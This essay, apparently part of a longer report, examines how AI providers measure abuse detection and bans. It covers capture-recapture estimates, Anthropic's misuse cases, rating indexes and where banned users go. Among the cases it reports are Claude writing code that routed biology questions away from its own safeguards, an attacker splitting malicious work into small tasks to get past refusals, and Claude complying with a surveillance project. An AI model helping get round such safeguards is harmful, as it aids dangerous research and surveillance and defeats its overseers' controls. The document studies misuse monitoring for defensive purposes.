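A high number of bans can even result from poor enforcement. If a fraudster opens 1,000 accounts one after another and contacts ten people from each before the provider bans it, the provider records 1,000 bans and he reaches 10,000 people. A provider that recognised his payment card and refused him a second account would record one ban, and he would reach ten people.

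How much offenders did before the provider stopped them is more informative, though it measures what the monitoring failed to prevent. For example, Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks for the Chinese studio that ran fake dating profiles.

To estimate how much harm the monitoring prevented, a provider needs a comparison. It could apply a new spam detector to a randomly chosen half of its accounts for two weeks, then have reviewers examine a random sample of messages from each half. If they found 50 spam messages per 10,000 in the half without the detector and 20 per 10,000 in the half with it, the detector would have removed about 60 per cent of the spam. This experiment would be acceptable for advertising spam but not for death threats, because the provider couldn't justify leaving half the accounts without the better detector.

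### Estimating what everyone missed

Outside reports can also help estimate how many offenders nobody has found. Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and return them, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

As an invented example, suppose a provider's own staff find 80 abusive accounts in a month. Outsiders name 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The staff therefore found 20 of the 50 that outsiders knew about, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all abusive accounts, their 80 are 40 per cent of the total:

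80 × 50 / 20 = 200

The two lists contain 110 different accounts (80 + 50 − 20), so about 90 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an account the staff have found is no more or less likely than any other to appear in an outside report. In practice, a careless fraudster who sends thousands of identical messages is easy for everyone to find. When staff and outsiders both find the same conspicuous offenders, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The same lists could have come from a much larger population:

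| | Conspicuous offenders | Discreet offenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| Staff find | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Outsiders name | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| On both lists | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Estimate | 40 | 300 | 200 from the combined lists |

Here 230 offenders are unseen instead of 90. Estimating the two groups separately gives the right answer, because the lists are independent within each group. A real provider can't sort offenders so neatly, but it can make separate estimates for different types of misuse, or for heavy and light users.

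The estimate is instead too high if outsiders and staff tend to find different people, because the overlap is then too small. For example, victims may report romance fraudsters whose polite messages look harmless to a classifier, while the classifier finds malware writers whose victims never learn that the attackers used AI. The method also can't count people whom neither outsiders nor staff have any chance of finding.

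Poor record-keeping could spoil the calculation. If staff investigate the 50 outside tips and add them all to their own list, that list grows to 110 and the overlap to 50. The formula then gives 110 × 50 / 50 = 110, as if nobody had gone undetected. Staff should therefore finalize their own list before they read the reports. They must also check the accusations, because if ten of the 50 people reported were innocent, the correct estimate would be 160 instead of 200.

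When the overlap is small, chance can also change the estimate considerably. It would be about 267 with 15 accounts on both lists and 160 with 25. The estimate is therefore a rough guide to whether the provider is missing a few offenders or most of them.

### How much attackers did before the ban

The cyberattacks in Anthropic's September report are some of the most detailed public evidence of what attackers can do before a provider stops them. All the attackers used Claude, but they did some of the work with other tools.

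| Attackers | Known length | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Not given | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one of them |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks on one stolen key; total not given | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 business customers of another company |
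| A group probably based in Changsha, China | At least about a month | Targeted roughly 50 organisations and took students' personal data from an education company |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | About four days for one campaign | Attacked around 30 AI companies after stealing keys from another |
| A French-speaking activist | A month | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases |

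Anthropic doesn't report the time from first misuse to ban for any of these cases, or explain how it found them. The table therefore can't show whether Anthropic's detectors were slow or whether it watched some of the attackers while tracing their other accounts. It does show that attackers did serious damage before Anthropic banned them.

Some attacks were so fast that even a very good monitoring team would have struggled to protect the first victim. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that took a day to act would have been too late for that company but could have protected the next one. If the activist's 14 break-ins were spread evenly over the month, stopping him after ten days would have spared about nine organisations.

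Anthropic's report gives more dates for influence operations. In one, a former editor at Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the ban apparently came at least two months after the vote.

Another case involved about 70 fake news sites that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency. The sites were already publishing nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, so by the same reasoning the network ran for at least eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the sites had attracted few real readers. Readership is a reasonable measure of harm, but a poor one of how quickly Anthropic found the network.

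Anthropic says the published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. They are therefore probably longer and more damaging than the average case Anthropic catches. They also exclude the operations Anthropic missed, some of which may have lasted even longer.

A company also has an interest in publishing cases that end with a successful ban, though Anthropic's report does include some failures. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less reliable when he split the work into small tasks. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and nothing stopped it. An assessor could reduce this selection bias by randomly sampling from all the cases a provider closed in a given period, including those it decided not to publish.

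### What the safety index covers

Outside ratings of AI companies may offer an independent judgement. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies. Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

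None of the index's 37 indicators measures how quickly a company finds an abusive account or whether its bans last. The closest ones cover bug bounties, companies' responses to major incidents, and whether they report serious incidents to governments. Several others use benchmarks that measure how a model answers harmful requests. The index praises OpenAI's openness in regularly reporting on the malicious users it has stopped, but it doesn't measure how many such users OpenAI catches.

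The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it relies mainly on public information and can't verify companies' claims. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Anthropic published its September cases. A high grade is therefore some evidence that a company is more open and better prepared than its competitors, but weak evidence that it would catch a romance fraudster.

Most of the independent tests described in earlier sections show whether someone can get a harmful answer, but not whether the company would notice that person and remove them. The UK AI Security Institute looked for jailbreaks, SecureBio measured refusals in biology, and Reuters' reporters tried to get sexualised pictures from Grok.

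To test enforcement, an outside organisation would plant accounts that it controls. A senior person at the provider would need to approve the test without warning the staff who handle abuse, and agree not to punish the testers. The testers could also pose as victims, submit reports through the public form, and measure how long it takes for someone to act.

### Where banned users go

The earlier calculation of when to ban someone began by assuming that a ban removes all the harm they do. If half of banned offenders give up and the rest move to another service where they do 80 per cent as much harm as before, bans prevent 60 per cent of the harm. If 90 per cent move and do 95 per cent as much harm, bans prevent only about 15 per cent.

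Anthropic describes one case where it could see what happened after a ban. In May 2026 it removed a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. One project aimed to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier had blocked requests for help with the project's grant application.

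The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban. Within weeks, he was continuing to develop the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. He also changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and added an automatic check that failed if those questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for these changes because the operator presented them as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

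Other offenders had built systems that no longer depended on the provider. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not affect it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) points out. A weapons group in Yemen had also built simulation software that worked offline. An early ban might have prevented much more than a late one, because these offenders would still have needed the provider's model to finish the work.

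A control can reduce harm even if the offender carries on with a weaker model. Anthropic's classifiers kept a researcher from using its stronger models for high-risk work on bird flu, so he used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 instead. He wanted to study mutations that might help the virus spread between mammals. By Anthropic's own estimate, the weaker models gave him mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model could have.

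These cases can't show what share of offenders move elsewhere. The provider can't tell someone who gives up from someone who downloads an open-weight model and continues on a private computer, because the traffic stops in both cases. Anthropic is also more likely to learn about people who return to Claude than about those who leave for good.

Two companies could measure some of the movement of banned users between their services by comparing coded user identifiers. Suppose one company bans 1,000 people, of whom 200 already have accounts with the other company. If 260 have accounts there a month later, about 60 may have moved because of the ban. The companies would also need to check whether the original 200 started using the second service more. Even coded identifiers are personal data, so the comparison would need legal safeguards. It would also miss everyone who switched to a private model.

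### Connecting use with harm

Providers see how people use their models, while banks, police and hospitals see much of the harm. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, by Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, proposes that governments combine data on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Governments would then use the results to choose specific safeguards.

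One precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which links doctors' observations about individual patients to a drug's effects across the population, and can add a warning or withdraw the drug. The UK's Office for National Statistics receives combined data from payment companies and can require businesses to answer surveys. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop suggest that governments ask AI companies for figures such as use by industry, region and purpose. Governments would start with a few figures, see which are useful, and then adjust what they ask for.

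Privacy is a serious objection because people put medical, financial and family matters into prompts. The paper suggests using donated conversations, or methods that analyse data without exposing individuals. But fraudsters are unlikely to donate their conversations. Combined data may also hide the small networks that matter most, which is why Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections when it investigates misuse.

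Companies also worry about trade secrets. Figures on which industries use a model could show competitors where to find customers. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop reply that limited publication might encourage useful competition, and that complete confidentiality can set commercial interests against public safety. Funding is another problem, because monitoring paid for by industry can be of poor quality. There is also a risk that details of incidents could help other offenders.

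The listed figures would be more useful for studying broad effects, such as hospitals' dependence on one model, than for judging how well a provider catches fraud. The number of people in Britain who use a chatbot for translation wouldn't show whether the retired teacher's £18,000 loss was linked to Daniel's account. Finding that out requires matching the messages she received with the provider's logs.

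Some of the proposal has since become practice. Serious-incident reports under the EU's Code of Practice link use to harm in individual cases, though they rarely cover ordinary fraud. Public incident databases are broader but don't include providers' usage data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one of them, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The 55 per cent rise could reflect more harm, more users or more press coverage. If the number of users doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per user fell.

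A limited trial could avoid many objections. With the victims' consent, police could send several providers the messages from 500 recent fraud reports. Each provider would search its logs and return only statistics: how many reports matched an account, how many of those accounts it had already found, and how long each had been active. No company would have to reveal its customers or its detectors, and police would not see anyone's conversations. The searches would miss some fraudsters because of edited text, private models or deleted logs, but the results would show what share of the matched accounts each provider had already found on its own.
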